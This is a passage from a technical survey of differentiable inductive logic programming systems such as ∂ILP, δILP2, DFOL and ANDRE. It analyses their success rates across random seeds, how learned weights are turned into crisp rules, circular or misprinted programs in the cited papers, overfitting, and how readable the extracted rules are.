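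ANDRE estimates how often a variable occurs in a rule by adding up 1 − p3 over all the atoms that contain it. If this estimate is M, the penalties are

- for a head variable, (M − 1)² if M is below 1, and a much milder penalty above 1
- for any other variable, e^(−12.5(M − 1)²) if M is below 2, and (M − 2)² from there on.

The second penalty is almost zero when the variable is absent, highest when it occurs once, and zero when it occurs twice. It would apply to the previous section's rule with an unnecessary atom, lt(A,B) ← inc(A,B), inc(A,C), because C occurs only once. The incomplete rule lt(A,B) ← lt(A,C) incurs both penalties because B is missing from the body and C occurs once.

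Further losses push each atom towards one of its three options, push M towards whole numbers and discourage duplicate rules. The two variable penalties start at zero and grow with the square of the training time elapsed. This lets ANDRE find atoms that predict the label before arranging them into valid rules.

ANDRE runs with different numbers of rules and keeps the most accurate model, so the user does not have to state how many rules the program needs. By default, it uses three random restarts per rule, each with 500 passes through the data.

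### Ten classical tasks

Sharifi and colleagues report that ANDRE learned fully accurate programs for all ten classical tasks they tried: predecessor, odd, even, less than, son, grandparent, related, father, directed edge and connected. In their comparison DFORL solves all ten as well. Seven of ANDRE's programs contain a recursive rule. The program for even numbers, with the variables renamed, is

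```
even(A) ← zero(A)
even(A) ← succ(B,A), not even(B)
even(A) ← succ(B,A), succ(C,B), even(C)
```

The first and third rules are sufficient. The second is true of numbers, but plain forward chaining would wrongly derive even(1) from it in the first round, when no number is yet known to be even. Training cannot reveal this error, because in the table "not even(B)" is 1 minus a known label. Prolog would give the right answers, because it determines whether B is even before applying the negation.

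Sharifi and colleagues list only five of the 11 columns that three variables allow for "less than". For predecessor they list one, which is the entire body of the correct rule. If they chose these columns by hand, they did part of the search before training began. The base rule for "less than" is printed with its arguments reversed, presumably by mistake, so it would derive lt(1,0) from the stated facts.

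Sharifi and colleagues name three limits of ANDRE. It suits fairly shallow rules and may struggle with deeply nested ones. It depends on the table, which may not preserve all the relational structure of a large knowledge graph. The extracted rules also depend on a threshold, because ANDRE leaves out any atom whose three probabilities are too evenly spread. At the standard setting, an atom with probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 stays in the rule, while one with 0.88, 0.06 and 0.06 is left out. Losing one atom can make a recursive rule wrong. For example, without inc(C,B), the rule for "less than" would derive the false statement lt(1,0) from lt(1,2).

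### Rules that go in circles

One-step training checks whether each positive example follows from the other labelled facts, which does not guarantee that it follows from the background alone. DFOL's program for multiples of three includes these rules:

```
fizz(A) ← zero(A)
fizz(A) ← succ(A,C), succ(B,C), fizz(B)
```

In the second rule, A and B have the same successor, so they are the same number. The rule therefore derives that A is a multiple of three from the fact that A is a multiple of three. DFOL excludes the head atom from the columns, but this rule's body uses B instead of A and so contains the same ground atom. The rule has a precision of 1, yet the complete program, which has one more circular rule, derives only fizz(0).

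DFOL's program for even numbers has a different fault. Its recursive rule, even(A) ← succ(A,C), succ(C,B), even(B), derives that a number is even from the number two above it being even. Every row of the table agrees with this rule, but forward chaining starts at 0 and has to go up, so the program derives only even(0). The program for odd numbers derives only odd(1). Gao and colleagues nevertheless report 100% accuracy on all three tasks, including on numbers beyond the training range. Unless the paper misprints the rules, the test, like the training, must have looked up the recursive atoms among the correct answers.

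*Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (Gao, Soldà and colleagues, 2026) revises part of this. It presents γILP, which learns rules from images and also looks up recursive atoms among the known facts. γILP learned "less than", odd and even from pictures of handwritten digits. For multiples of three and five, however, the paper lists the programs of both γILP and DFORL as incomplete, and notes that γILP's rule "can only describe the constant zero".

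Gao and colleagues attribute these failures to the number of variables. With only the successor relation, the recursive rule needs four variables for multiples of three and six for multiples of five. That cannot be the whole explanation. In the 2022 experiment on multiples of five, the background also contained the relations "plus two" and "plus three", so a rule with three variables would have been enough:

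```
buzz(A) ← buzz(B), plus2(B,C), plus3(C,A)
```

DFOL still returned only the base rule and two circular ones. Circular rules and recursive rules that build a chain both have a precision of 1 on the table, so the precision test doesn't favor the chain-building rule.

### Why invented predicates don't fit the table

∂ILP learned complete programs for multiples of three and five using invented predicates. The table cannot include invented predicates, because each column needs its values before training starts and no one has labelled these predicates.

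DFOL has what Gao and colleagues call auxiliary predicates, but they are much more limited. DFOL can build a rule by averaging several rows of weights. If one row selects mother(A,C) and another selects father(C,B), the average is a rule for grandparent. Gao and colleagues interpret the two rows as definitions of "parent", but they are only parts of one rule's body. DFOL never assigns truth values to the auxiliary predicate itself, so the predicate cannot be recursive. γILP's predicate invention instead uses a language model to name relations between shapes in a picture.

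The task of finding nodes on a cycle shows the effect of this limit. dNL-ILP solved it by inventing a recursive "path" predicate that covers cycles of any length. DFOL instead found nine rules with at most three variables, such as

```
cyclic(A) ← edge(A,C), edge(C,B), edge(B,A)
```

These nine rules fit the training graph, whose cycles have two or three edges, but none of them applies to a simple ring of four nodes.

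A user can work around the problem by labelling the helper and training on it first as a separate task, as Payani and Fekri did with addition before multiplication. DFOL can learn "plus two" this way. But the user must know in advance which helper the target needs.

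## Getting a successful run despite random seeds and local minima

A number called the seed sets the random initial weights of a differentiable system. Gradient descent goes downhill from these weights and can end in a local minimum, so changing only the seed can determine whether ∂ILP learns the right program or stops at a wrong one. Users therefore run the system with several seeds and keep the best result. The number of runs needed varies greatly between tasks.

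### How often ∂ILP succeeds

Evans and Grefenstette ran each of their 20 tasks 200 times with different starting weights. They counted a run as successful if its mean squared error on new data was below 0.0001. The table shows the percentage of successful runs for ten of the tasks, with ∂ILP's standard operators and with three alternatives. The Łukasiewicz operator replaces the product xy with max(0, x + y − 1). The last column is for runs that keep the product but combine an atom's old and new values by taking the maximum instead of the probabilistic sum.

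| Task | Standard | Minimum for "and" | Łukasiewicz for "and" | Maximum between rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than, list membership, connected nodes (each) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Nodes on a cycle | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Even, with the helper "odd" | 100 | 44 | 52 | 34 |
| Length of a list | 92.5 | 59 | 6 | 82 |
| Next to a red node (not recursive) | 50.5 | 40 | 1 | 42 |
| Even, with the helper "plus two" | 48.5 | 28 | 6 | 20.5 |
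| Multiples of five ("Buzz") | 14 | 35 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| Multiples of three ("Fizz") | 10 | 1.5 | 0 | 5.5 |

Every run succeeded on the seven of the 20 tasks that need no invented predicate, whichever operators ∂ILP used. Three of those seven are recursive ("less than", list membership and connected nodes), so recursion alone does not explain the failures. "Next to a red node" is not recursive but needs an invented predicate, and runs on it failed about as often as runs on "even" with "plus two".

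In a task without a helper, a single table holds a weight for every candidate program, so training can raise the right program's weight directly. Purgał and colleagues compare this to brute-force search. With a helper, the program is split across two or more tables, and ∂ILP has to find the right entry in each.

Success rates also depend on tuning. Evans and Grefenstette first tried several optimisers, learning rates and spreads of the starting weights, with 20 runs per setting on each of ten tasks. They looked for settings that solved every task in at least one of its 20 runs (5%). For multiples of five, they report a success rate of 30% in the text but 14% in the table. If both figures come from 200 runs, chance is unlikely to explain the gap, so the settings may have differed.

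### Why the starting weights matter

A helper and the rule that uses it are each useful only if the other is correct. In the "even" task, let q be the probability of the right clause for "plus two", and r the probability of the right pair of clauses for "even". The value of even(2) from these clauses is then rq. If r is 0.01, raising q from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.001 to this value. The cross-entropy loss partly compensates, because it penalises very low values heavily. But every wrong combination that also raises even(2) still competes with the right one.

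The seed determines how large q and r are at the start. ∂ILP draws its initial weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The helper has 39 candidate clauses, and a clause with a weight of 2 starts with a probability of about 0.11, while one with a weight of −2 starts with about 0.002. The right clause can therefore be over 50 times more probable at the start of one run than another.

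Multiples of three are harder to learn because the solution needs two helper predicates, "plus three" and "plus two", with one defined in terms of the other. The value for 3 is a product of three probabilities, so if each is 0.1, the value is 0.001. Deriving 6 uses the same step twice, which gives 0.000001. Longer chains of inference shrink the gradients in the same way.

Gradient descent can also get stuck at near-solutions. For multiples of five, ∂ILP trains on the numbers 0 to 9, of which only 0 and 5 are positive. The base rule covers 0, so 5 is the only positive example left for the recursive rule. Suppose the current rules give 5 and the eight negative numbers the same value v. The loss is then lowest at v = 1/9, where it averages 0.31 per example, compared with 0.69 if every value were 0.5. Gradient descent can settle there because raising v increases the loss on the negative examples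 and lowering it increases the loss on 5.

Correct programs can also interfere with each other. The helper for "even" may mean "plus two" or "minus two", as long as the recursive rule uses it in the matching direction:

```
even(X) ← even(Y), pred(Y,X)     if pred(A,B) means B = A + 2
even(X) ← even(Y), pred(X,Y)     if pred(A,B) means B = A − 2
```

Let r be the probability of the rule with pred(Y,X) and q the probability of "plus two", so the other rule and "minus two" have probabilities 1 − r and 1 − q. The value of even(2) is then rq + (1 − r)(1 − q). It is 1 at the two perfect solutions, r = q = 1 and r = q = 0. At r = q = 0.5 it is 0.5, and changing r or q alone doesn't change it, so the gradient is zero. A run with random weights almost never starts exactly at this point, but one that starts near it makes slow progress.

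Many programs have the same meaning, as with the Florentine families, but some meanings have far more programs than others. In a small example from Tiwari and colleagues, cheating can spread between friends in a class of five students. Ten rules, each of which lets it spread from one student to one friend, can be combined into 1,024 programs with only ten outcomes. The cheating never spreads in 256 of the programs, while only 32 produce one particular outcome in which it reaches three of the other four students. A learner that starts from a random mixture of rules is therefore closer to some outcomes than to others before it sees any data.

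### Operators that block the gradient

The Łukasiewicz operator gives zero, with no gradient, whenever its two inputs add up to less than 1. This is harmless if one input is a known fact. In the body lt(A,C), inc(C,B), for example, inc(C,B) has the value 1, so the operator returns the value of lt(A,C) and the gradient passes through. This is probably why "less than" still succeeds every time.

The task of identifying nodes on a cycle is different because ∂ILP learns the rule circular(A) ← pred(A,A) and repeats the atom to fill the second place in the body. If pred(A,A) has the value x, the body has the value max(0, 2x − 1), which is zero until x exceeds 0.5. The helper predicate pred therefore receives no gradient from the target early in training, and the success rate falls from 100% to 0%.

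The minimum and the maximum pass the gradient to only one input (see the first section). Suppose an atom has the value 0.4 and a later round derives it with the value 0.3. If ∂ILP combines the rounds by taking the maximum, the atom stays at 0.4, and the rule that produced 0.3 gets no gradient. This may be why the rate for "even" with "odd" drops to 34%.

Over δILP2's 25 rounds, however, the probabilistic sum is the greater problem. If a rule derives an atom with value v in every round, the probabilistic sum reaches 1 − (1 − v)^25. With v = 0.3, the result is 0.9999, and its gradient with respect to v is only 0.005. With the maximum, the value stays at 0.3 and the gradient is 1. The better operator therefore depends partly on the number of rounds.

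### How many runs to plan for

If one run succeeds with probability p, then n independent runs all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of at least one success, a user needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

runs, rounded up.

| Task in ∂ILP | Success rate | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a list | 92.5% | 2 |
| Even, with "plus two" | 48.5% | 5 |
| Multiples of five | 14% | 20 |
| Multiples of three | 10% | 29 |
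| Multiples of three, with the minimum for "and" | 1.5% | 199 |

These figures are approximate. A rate of 14% means 28 successes in 200 runs, which is consistent with a true rate from about 10% to 20%. Over that range, a 95% chance of at least one success takes 14 to 29 runs. On a new task, the user does not know the success rate p. Twenty-nine failures in a row suggest that p is below about 10%, but they do not show that the template excludes the solution.

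It helps to restart one task at a time. Evans and Grefenstette first had ∂ILP learn multiples of three, then supplied the helpers "plus two" and "plus three" as background facts for multiples of five. The 14% success rate on multiples of five applies only after the earlier task has succeeded. Planning 29 runs for multiples of three and 20 for multiples of five gives about a 90% chance of solving both. A user who restarted both tasks after every failure would succeed in only 1.4% of attempts, and would need 213 attempts for a 95% chance of success.

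The user also has to recognise the successful run. Evans and Grefenstette suggest doing, say, 100 runs and choosing the one with the lowest loss on the training data. At a success rate of 10%, the chance that all 100 fail is about 0.003%. They consider this safe because ∂ILP has almost no room to memorise examples. With looser templates, though, a run can fit the training data and still be wrong. They also suggest, but did not test, stopping unpromising runs early by checking after a fixed number of steps how far the probabilities have concentrated on a few clauses.

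### What happens with generic templates

Evans and Grefenstette measured their rates using templates they wrote for each task. Purgał and colleagues retested ∂ILP with δILP2's generic templates and compared the two systems. They gave ∂ILP the exact number of templates each task needed and gave 150 to δILP2. The last two columns count only runs whose final true-or-false program was correct on new data.

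| Task | ∂ILP, tailored templates | ∂ILP, generic templates | δILP2, generic templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than (or equal, in the last two columns) | 100 | 100 | 30 |
| List membership | 100 | 84 | 17 |
| Connected nodes | 100 | 24 | 40 |
| Nodes on a cycle | 100 | 0 | 19 |
| Length of a list | 92.5 | 0 | 25 |
| Even | 48.5 or 100 | 70 | 92 |
| Multiples of three | 10 | 0 | 91 |
| Multiples of five, with extra facts | 14 | out of memory | 77 |
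| Multiples of five, without extra facts | not tested | out of memory | 61 |
| Y = X + 2 | not tested | 100 | 99 |
| Y = X + 4 | not tested | 0 | 4 |

Without a tailored template, ∂ILP's success rate on the length task fell from 92.5% to 0%, and no run reached a low training loss. The template may not account for the whole drop, because Purgał and colleagues also trained for 2,000 steps instead of 6,000 and used their own implementation of ∂ILP.

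δILP2 does much better on multiples of three and five but worse on "less than" and list membership, where ∂ILP can fit every candidate program in one table. By the restart formula, δILP2 needs four runs for multiples of five without extra facts, nine for "less than or equal" and 74 for Y = X + 4.

The last result is surprising because the program for Y = X + 4 is so short:

```
plus4(X,Y) ← plus2(X,Z), plus2(Z,Y)
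plus2(X,Y) ← succ(X,Z), succ(Z,Y)
```

Evans and Grefenstette had suggested that tasks requiring more learned predicates are usually harder. This program has only two, fewer than the multiples-of-five task requires. Purgał and colleagues propose that the difficulty comes instead from learned predicates that connect two arguments through a third variable, such as Z here. Such a variable is called existential because the rule only requires that some suitable value for it exists.

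δILP2 evaluates the rule by taking the maximum over all values of Z, so only the atoms for the maximizing Z receive a gradient. Suppose that partway through training plus2(0,2) and plus2(2,4) both have the value 0.3, while the wrong atoms plus2(0,1) and plus2(1,4) have the values 0.6 and 0.2. For plus4(0,4), the product is 0.09 for the correct choice, Z = 2, and 0.12 for the wrong choice, Z = 1. The maximum is at Z = 1, so training on this example raises the values of the two wrong atoms.

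A program for multiples of five can avoid this problem by using one-argument helpers for the remainders 1 to 4. Each helper has a rule such as rem2(X) ← succ(Y,X), rem1(Y). Y is also existential, but the given facts allow it only one value, the number before X.

The success rates fit this explanation. Going from Y = X + 2 to Y = X + 4 lowers the success rate from 99% to 4%, while going from even numbers to multiples of five lowers it only from 92% to 61%. But an existential variable alone cannot be enough to cause failure, since Y = X + 2 also needs one. Failures seem to start when the atoms that contain the variable are still being learned.

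### Extra predicates compared with extra runs

A system with many spare predicates might succeed more often simply because it makes many attempts at once. Purgał and colleagues tested this on multiples of six by varying the number of templates in δILP2.

| Templates | Runs | Correct programs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10,000 | 0% |
| 5 | 10,000 | 0.11% |
| 50 | 100 | 60% |

Any solution needs at least three templates, and one that avoids two-argument helpers needs at least five. Purgał and colleagues estimate that a user would need about 5,000 runs with three templates, or 750 with five, to match a single run with 50. The 5,000 figure is very rough because it rests on two successful runs out of 10,000, both correct only with fuzzy truth values.

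Fifty predicates can be divided into ten groups of five. If these groups behaved like ten independent runs, the chance of success would be about 1%, not 60%. The actual chance is higher because predicates can combine across groups. There are over two million ways to choose five predicates from 50, and a helper that happens to become useful is available to all the other predicates, whereas separate runs cannot share helpers.

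A run with 50 templates also has more weights, with 93,600 before any pruning compared with 1,260 for five templates. Even so, 750 small runs would train about ten times as many weights in total as one large run. Purgał and colleagues conclude only that restarts cannot account for the benefit of extra predicates, not that extra predicates are always better than extra runs.

### Later evidence on dNL-ILP

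Payani and Fekri give no success rate across random seeds in their 2019 paper on dNL-ILP. Their earlier paper, *Learning Algorithms via Neural Logic Networks*, reports that 100% of runs were correct on arithmetic tasks that include multiples of three and five, but doesn't give the number of runs.

In *Differentiable Logic Machines*, Zimmer, Feng and colleagues (2021) found much lower success rates on other tasks. They ran dNL-ILP with ten seeds on each of ten tasks about family trees and graphs, and counted the seeds that reached full accuracy on the training data. All ten seeds succeeded on two tasks, eight succeeded on "grandparent", and four succeeded on "has a sister". None succeeded on the other six tasks, which included "uncle" and finding nodes linked by a path of at most four edges.

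These results provide little evidence about recursion, because every task can be defined without it. Zimmer and colleagues also tuned dNL-ILP themselves and allowed it at most one helper and three variables. Their definition of "maternal great uncle" uses two helpers, "uncle" and "brother", so dNL-ILP may have failed there because of these limits rather than its starting weights. With only ten seeds, all the runs would also fail about 6% of the time even if the true success rate were 25%.

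Their own system, called DLM, builds new predicates in layers. Each layer joins predicates from the layer before with "and" or "or", and a softmax chooses which ones to join. All ten seeds succeeded on seven of the tasks, and seven to nine on the rest. Three additions to training helped:

- random noise in the softmax weights, which smooths out small dips in the loss
- a "temperature" that divides the weights and falls during training, so that choices start soft and become sharp
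- dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training.

In a separate test with five seeds per task, the share of runs that produced fully accurate, readable rules was 58% without noise, 70% without dropout and 95% with everything included. On a task with a 58% success rate, a user would need four runs for a 95% chance of at least one success, compared with one run at a 95% rate. But as the temperature falls, the system's choices become sharp and hard to revise, so Zimmer and colleagues had trouble when they first trained on small problems and then moved to larger ones.

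There is less evidence about how random seeds affect other systems. Campero, Pareja and colleagues (2018), in *Logical Rule Induction and Theory Learning Using Neural Theorem Proving*, represent each predicate as a list of numbers and learn which predicates belong in each rule. On most of ∂ILP's tasks, they report success rates at least as high as ∂ILP's. They fix the positions of the variables in each rule in advance, much as Metagol's metarules do, so the system has less to learn.

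More recently, Sharifi and colleagues compared ANDRE with other systems by the accuracy of the final program, giving a single result per task that doesn't show how outcomes vary between runs or templates. With ANDRE's default of three restarts, each run would need a success rate of about 63% for a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. Their comparison lists ∂ILP's accuracy on "even" as zero, although ∂ILP solved that task in 48.5% or 100% of Evans and Grefenstette's runs, depending on the template.

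### Why restarting does not help a search

Metagol has no random starting weights, so running it again with the same input gives the same result. Evans and Grefenstette gave Metagol and ∂ILP 24 hours per task. After corresponding with Andrew Cropper, one of Metagol's developers, they found that all three of Metagol's failures on their 20 tasks were caused by an infinite loop in which a recursive metarule kept following a cycle in the data. More time would not have helped. The user would have had to change the metarules or the data, or add a check for repeated goals.

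Extra training steps rarely get a ∂ILP run out of a local minimum, so that time is better spent on a new seed. If Popper runs out of time, however, a longer limit can be enough, because it lets Popper reach larger programs. The order of the search can decide which of several equally small programs Popper returns.

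## Extracting readable rules and checking them

Training a differentiable system produces a set of weights. To get rules that people can read and run on new data, the user has to convert the weights into a crisp program, which uses only true and false values. This program can be wrong even when the training loss is close to zero, so it needs its own tests.

### From weights to a program

The full procedure has five steps:

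1. Keep the clauses or atoms whose weights pass a threshold, or those with the largest weights.
2. Write them out as ordinary rules, and drop every invented predicate that the target does not use, directly or through other predicates.
3. Delete atoms that make no difference.
4. Run the program with ordinary logic, starting from the background facts alone, until no new atoms appear.
5. Compare the results with the right answers on larger inputs than those in the training data.

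The systems differ mainly in the first step.

| System | What the weights describe | What the crisp program keeps |
|---|---|---|
| ∂ILP | pairs of clauses | clauses with a probability above 0.1 |
| dNL-ILP | each atom in each rule, and each rule | memberships close to 1 |
| δILP2 | candidate atoms for each place in a rule | the atom with the largest weight in each place |
| ANDRE | three options for each atom | the most probable option, if it is certain enough |

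Evans and Grefenstette call their threshold of 0.1 arbitrary, but the exact value hardly matters when one pair of clauses has nearly all the probability. They check for this with the entropy of the probabilities, −Σ p ln p, which is zero when one pair has probability 1. On error-free data, ∂ILP's solutions had zero entropy unless training got stuck in a local minimum.

The threshold matters when the probability is spread out. If two pairs have probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15, ∂ILP keeps both, so a wrong clause with 15% of the weight counts in full. If all 464 definitions of "less than" are equally likely, none passes the threshold and ∂ILP extracts no program. δILP2 takes the largest weight, which always produces a program, even when the choice is uncertain.

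ANDRE combines the two ideas by taking the most probable of its three options (include the atom, include its negation or leave it out) only if their entropy is at most 0.4, and otherwise leaving the atom out. For noisy data, Sharifi and colleagues raise the limit to 0.8. This higher limit has no effect when one option has zero probability, because the entropy of the other two never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69. An atom with a probability of 0.51 of being included and 0.49 of being left out would therefore become a full condition of the rule.

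In δILP2, the first step yields 300 clauses and 600 body atoms, since there are 150 learned predicates with two clauses each and two atoms per clause. Most of the simplification comes from the second step, in which Purgał and colleagues trim their programs to the predicates that the target depends on.

### Deleting unnecessary atoms

Payani and Fekri delete an atom from a dNL-ILP rule if the training loss stays the same without it. They have to recheck the loss after every deletion. For example, if a rule body contains both inc(C,B) and succ(C,B), which mean the same thing, they can delete either atom but not both.

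This test finds atoms that are unnecessary on the training data, which is not quite the same as unnecessary. Take the rule

```
next_to_red(A) ← edge(A,B), red(B)
```

If every node with an outgoing edge in the training graph happens to have a red neighbour, deleting red(B) from the rule does not change the loss. The shorter rule then fails on a graph where a node has neighbours but none are red. A user can avoid this by also testing each deletion on separate data.

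### Running the program on larger inputs

Rules with almost crisp weights can work on short chains but fail on long ones. Suppose each recursive step multiplies an atom's value by 0.95. After ten steps the value is 0.60, and after 50 it is 0.08. A crisp program doesn't have this decay, so the user should extract the rules before testing them on larger inputs.

Testing larger numbers also takes more rounds. The "plus two" program for even numbers derives even(0) in round 1 and even(20) in round 11, so a limit that was sufficient for the numbers up to 10 would make a correct program look wrong. Running until no new facts appear avoids this. Starting from the background facts alone also exposes circular rules like those DFOL learned for multiples of three.

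Evans and Grefenstette trained "even" on the numbers 0 to 10 and tested it on larger numbers. They trained multiples of three on 0 to 6 and tested it on 7, 8 and 9. They ran these tests with the learned weights, not the extracted rules. The two give the same answers if the weights are fully crisp.

### Programs that work only with fuzzy values

Purgał and colleagues call a run fuzzily correct if its weighted program gives the right answers, and correct if the crisp program does too. The next table shows the percentage of runs that passed each test on new data. It includes their re-run of ∂ILP with generic templates. The averages cover the 15 tasks that fitted in memory for both systems.

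| Task | ∂ILP, fuzzy | ∂ILP, crisp | δILP2, fuzzy | δILP2, crisp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected nodes | 100 | 24 | 41 | 40 |
| Undirected edge | 100 | 19 | 94 | 94 |
| Node with two children | 100 | 61 | 100 | 74 |
| Next to a red node | 90 | 46 | 99 | 94 |
| Even | 94 | 70 | 99 | 92 |
| Average of 15 tasks | 66 | 47 | 64 | 60 |

∂ILP and δILP2 perform about equally on the fuzzy test, but δILP2 does much better on the crisp test because ∂ILP loses more than a quarter of its successes when its weights are converted into rules.

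The probabilistic sum may explain part of this loss. Suppose that on the connected-nodes task the correct pair of clauses has a probability of 0.3, and a pair containing only the base rule has 0.4. In each round, the correct pair adds a little to the value of every longer path. Over the 25 rounds in these experiments, the value for a path of two edges rises above 0.999, so the weighted program looks right. But the crisp program keeps only the pair with the largest weight, which here is the base-rule pair, so it finds only nodes joined by a single edge. δILP2 takes the maximum between rounds, so small contributions do not add up.

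In this example, ∂ILP's original threshold of 0.1 would have kept both pairs and produced a correct program. Some failures in the re-run may therefore come from choosing the largest weight instead of using a threshold. Purgał and colleagues do not compare the two methods.

Crisp programs can also derive atoms that should be false. A δILP2 predicate always has two clauses, even if it needs only one. Suppose that in the spare clause, the highest-weighted atom in each of the two body positions has a weight of only 0.3, and the other candidates are false. When both of these atoms are true, the body has the value 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, which is close enough to false. After extraction the body's value is 1, so the program may derive a negative example.

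Purgał and colleagues add that fuzzy solutions usually generalise worse. They work with the number of rounds used in training but fail on unseen input.

### Programs that fit only the training data

A crisp program can also classify every training example correctly but make mistakes on new ones. How often this happens in δILP2 depends heavily on the task. Of the runs whose crisp program was correct on the training data, the last column below shows the share that were also correct on new data.

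| Task | Correct on training data (%) | Correct on new data (%) | Share that carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 92 | 92 | 100% |
| Multiples of three | 91 | 91 | 100% |
| Multiples of five, with extra facts | 97 | 77 | 79% |
| List membership | 37 | 17 | 46% |
| Grandparent | 92 | 38 | 41% |
| Connected nodes | 98 | 40 | 41% |
| Nodes on a cycle | 90 | 19 | 21% |

The number line probably helps rules for the first two tasks work on new data, because it looks the same everywhere and a rule that works up to 10 usually works up to 20. A family tree or a graph has accidental features, such as a person with no sisters or a cycle of a particular length, and a system with 150 predicates can build rules that rely on them in many ways. Extra facts can also lead to rules that fit only the training data. Without the "plus two" and "plus three" relations, fewer runs solved multiples of five (61%),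 but every run that fitted the training data also worked on new data.

∂ILP shows almost no gap of this kind. In the re-run, its results on training data and new data were identical for 13 of the 15 tasks, and differed by at most three percentage points on the other two, "grandparent" and nodes on a cycle. ∂ILP hardly ever solved those two, so they are weak evidence either way. The connected-nodes task is a better comparison. All of ∂ILP's fuzzy solutions to it also worked on new data, while fewer than half of δILP2's did.

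### When the lowest training loss is a safe guide

Evans and Grefenstette advise keeping the run with the lowest training loss. Their reasoning is that ∂ILP can't memorise examples, because its rules contain no constants. For the same reason, they chose the learning rate and other settings using the training data.

The re-run supports them on memorising, but the argument also requires the weights to be crisp. All the fuzzy solutions for connected nodes fitted the training data, yet only 24% of the runs gave correct rules. The user can check for crispness by looking at the entropy or by recomputing the loss with the extracted program.

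The examples must also rule out wrong general rules, since a rule without constants can still be false. DFOL's nine rules for nodes on a cycle contain no constants and fit the training graph, but they miss every simple ring of four nodes. Evans and Grefenstette reduced this risk by training on two graphs and using hand-written templates that allowed few alternative rules.

The argument fails with generic templates and many spare predicates. If the run with the lowest loss is no more likely to be correct than any other run that fits, the user has a 41% chance of picking a correct program for "grandparent" and a 21% chance for nodes on a cycle. To improve these odds, the user can hold back some data and test several fitted programs on it. For nodes on a cycle, the user would need to test about 13 programs for a 95% chance of including a correct one. The user then needs fresh data for a final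 check, because the held-back data was used to choose the program.

Search-based systems such as Metagol and Popper avoid the first problem because they work with crisp programs throughout. They can still return a program that fits a small set of examples but does not generalize, such as the non-recursive definition of "less than" that Popper might learn from the numbers 0 to 2.

### What the extracted rules look like

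A correct program is not always easy to read. In one experiment, Evans and Grefenstette gave ∂ILP pairs of handwritten digits from 0 to 5 and asked whether the left one was smaller. A separate neural network, trained beforehand, recognised the digits. The atom image1(X) means that the left image shows X, and image2(X) does the same for the right image. One solution was

```
target() ← image2(X), pred1(X)
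pred1(X) ← image1(Y), pred2(Y,X)
pred2(X,Y) ← succ(X,Y)
pred2(X,Y) ← pred2(Z,Y), pred2(X,Z)
```

Here pred2 is the familiar "less than", and the first two rules apply it to the images. Another run produced

```
target() ← image2(X), pred1(X)
pred1(X) ← succ(Y,X), pred2(X,Y)
pred2(X,Y) ← succ(Y,X), image1(Y)
pred2(X,Y) ← succ(Y,X), pred2(Y,Z)
```

This program counts up from the left digit and checks whether it reaches the right digit. If the left image shows 1 and the right image shows 4, it derives pred2(2,1), pred2(3,2) and pred2(4,3), then pred1(4) and the target.

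The second argument of pred2 is always one less than the first, so it adds nothing. Without it, and with a better name, the program becomes shorter than the plain one:

```
target() ← image2(X), above(X)
above(X) ← succ(Y,X), image1(Y)
above(X) ← succ(Y,X), above(Y)
```

Deleting atoms one at a time would not find this version, because it requires removing an argument from a predicate.

Nor does a readable program have to be correct. For recognising even digits, the ∂ILP paper prints these rules and describes pred1 as "even" and pred2 as "odd":

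```
pred1(X) ← zero(X)
pred1(X) ← succ(Y,X), pred2(Y)
pred2(Y) ← succ(Y,X), pred1(Y)
```

When run as printed, the rules derive pred2(0) from pred1(0), then derive pred1(1), and eventually classify every digit as even. The last rule is presumably a misprint for pred2(X) ← succ(Y,X), pred1(Y). Running the rules once reveals the error, which is easy to miss when reading them.

The sorting rules from dNL-ILP are hard to read for a different reason. Payani and Fekri count 12 variables in them, because each of the four lists also appears as its first part and its last element. In the longer rule, three of the six atoms only state that two of these parts are equal. If H+[X] stands for the list H followed by the element X, these three atoms disappear:

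```
sort(H+[X], S+[M]) ← sort(H, P+[M]), gt(M,X), sort(P+[X], S)
```

This is the same insertion sort step as before, with M as the largest element of H. A reader of the learned rule has to work out which equalities only copy a value.

Programs from δILP2 add the problem of unnamed helpers. Purgał and colleagues show one of its solutions for multiples of five as a diagram of which predicates depend on which. A tidy program of this type, with numbers for the helpers, might look like this:

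```
target(X) ← zero(X)
target(X) ← succ(Y,X), p71(Y)
p71(X) ← succ(Y,X), p12(Y)
p12(X) ← succ(Y,X), p140(Y)
p140(X) ← succ(Y,X), p33(Y)
p33(X) ← succ(Y,X), target(Y)
```

The helpers stand for the remainders 4, 3, 2 and 1, but a reader has to follow the whole chain to see this. Real output would be longer because every predicate has two clauses.

Metagol's programs are usually more regular, because every clause follows a metarule that the user already knows. But Metagol gives its helper predicates names such as even_1, which don't describe their meaning, in this case "plus two". The original Popper invents no predicates, so the user supplies all the names in its programs, and its preference for small programs leaves few atoms to delete. Its two rules for "less than" need no cleaning up.

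### Whether people can use the rules

*Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) measured the comprehensibility of a logic program as the average accuracy with which people can apply it to new cases after studying it briefly.

Their first experiment had 78 cognitive science students who had all taken a course in Prolog. Each student saw four hand-written programs about a family tree and answered seven questions on each. The last program defined "ancestor", which has the same recursive form as "less than". With the variables renamed, its least helpful version was

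```
p(A,B) ← p1(A,B)
p(A,B) ← p1(A,C), p(C,B)
p1(A,B) ← q1(A,B)
p1(A,B) ← q2(A,B)
```

with q1 for "father" and q2 for "mother". Other students saw the real names. The researchers also varied whether a program used the helper p1 ("parent"), and whether students had to suggest a name for p before or after the questions.

| Program | Students who named it correctly | Average score, correct name | Average score, wrong name | Average score, all 78 |
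|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 | 6.68 | 5.15 | 5.7 |
| Grandparent | 50 | 6.56 | 5.04 | 5.9 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 | 6.76 | 5.78 | 6.2 |
| Ancestor (recursive) | 32 | 5.75 | 3.08 | 4.2 |

The students found the recursive program, "ancestor", the hardest to name, although it is much shorter than the eight rules that define "great-grandparent" without a helper. Their wrong names for it were often too general, such as "related". They all saw it last, so tiredness may account for some of the drop in performance, but by then they had also practised on three other programs.

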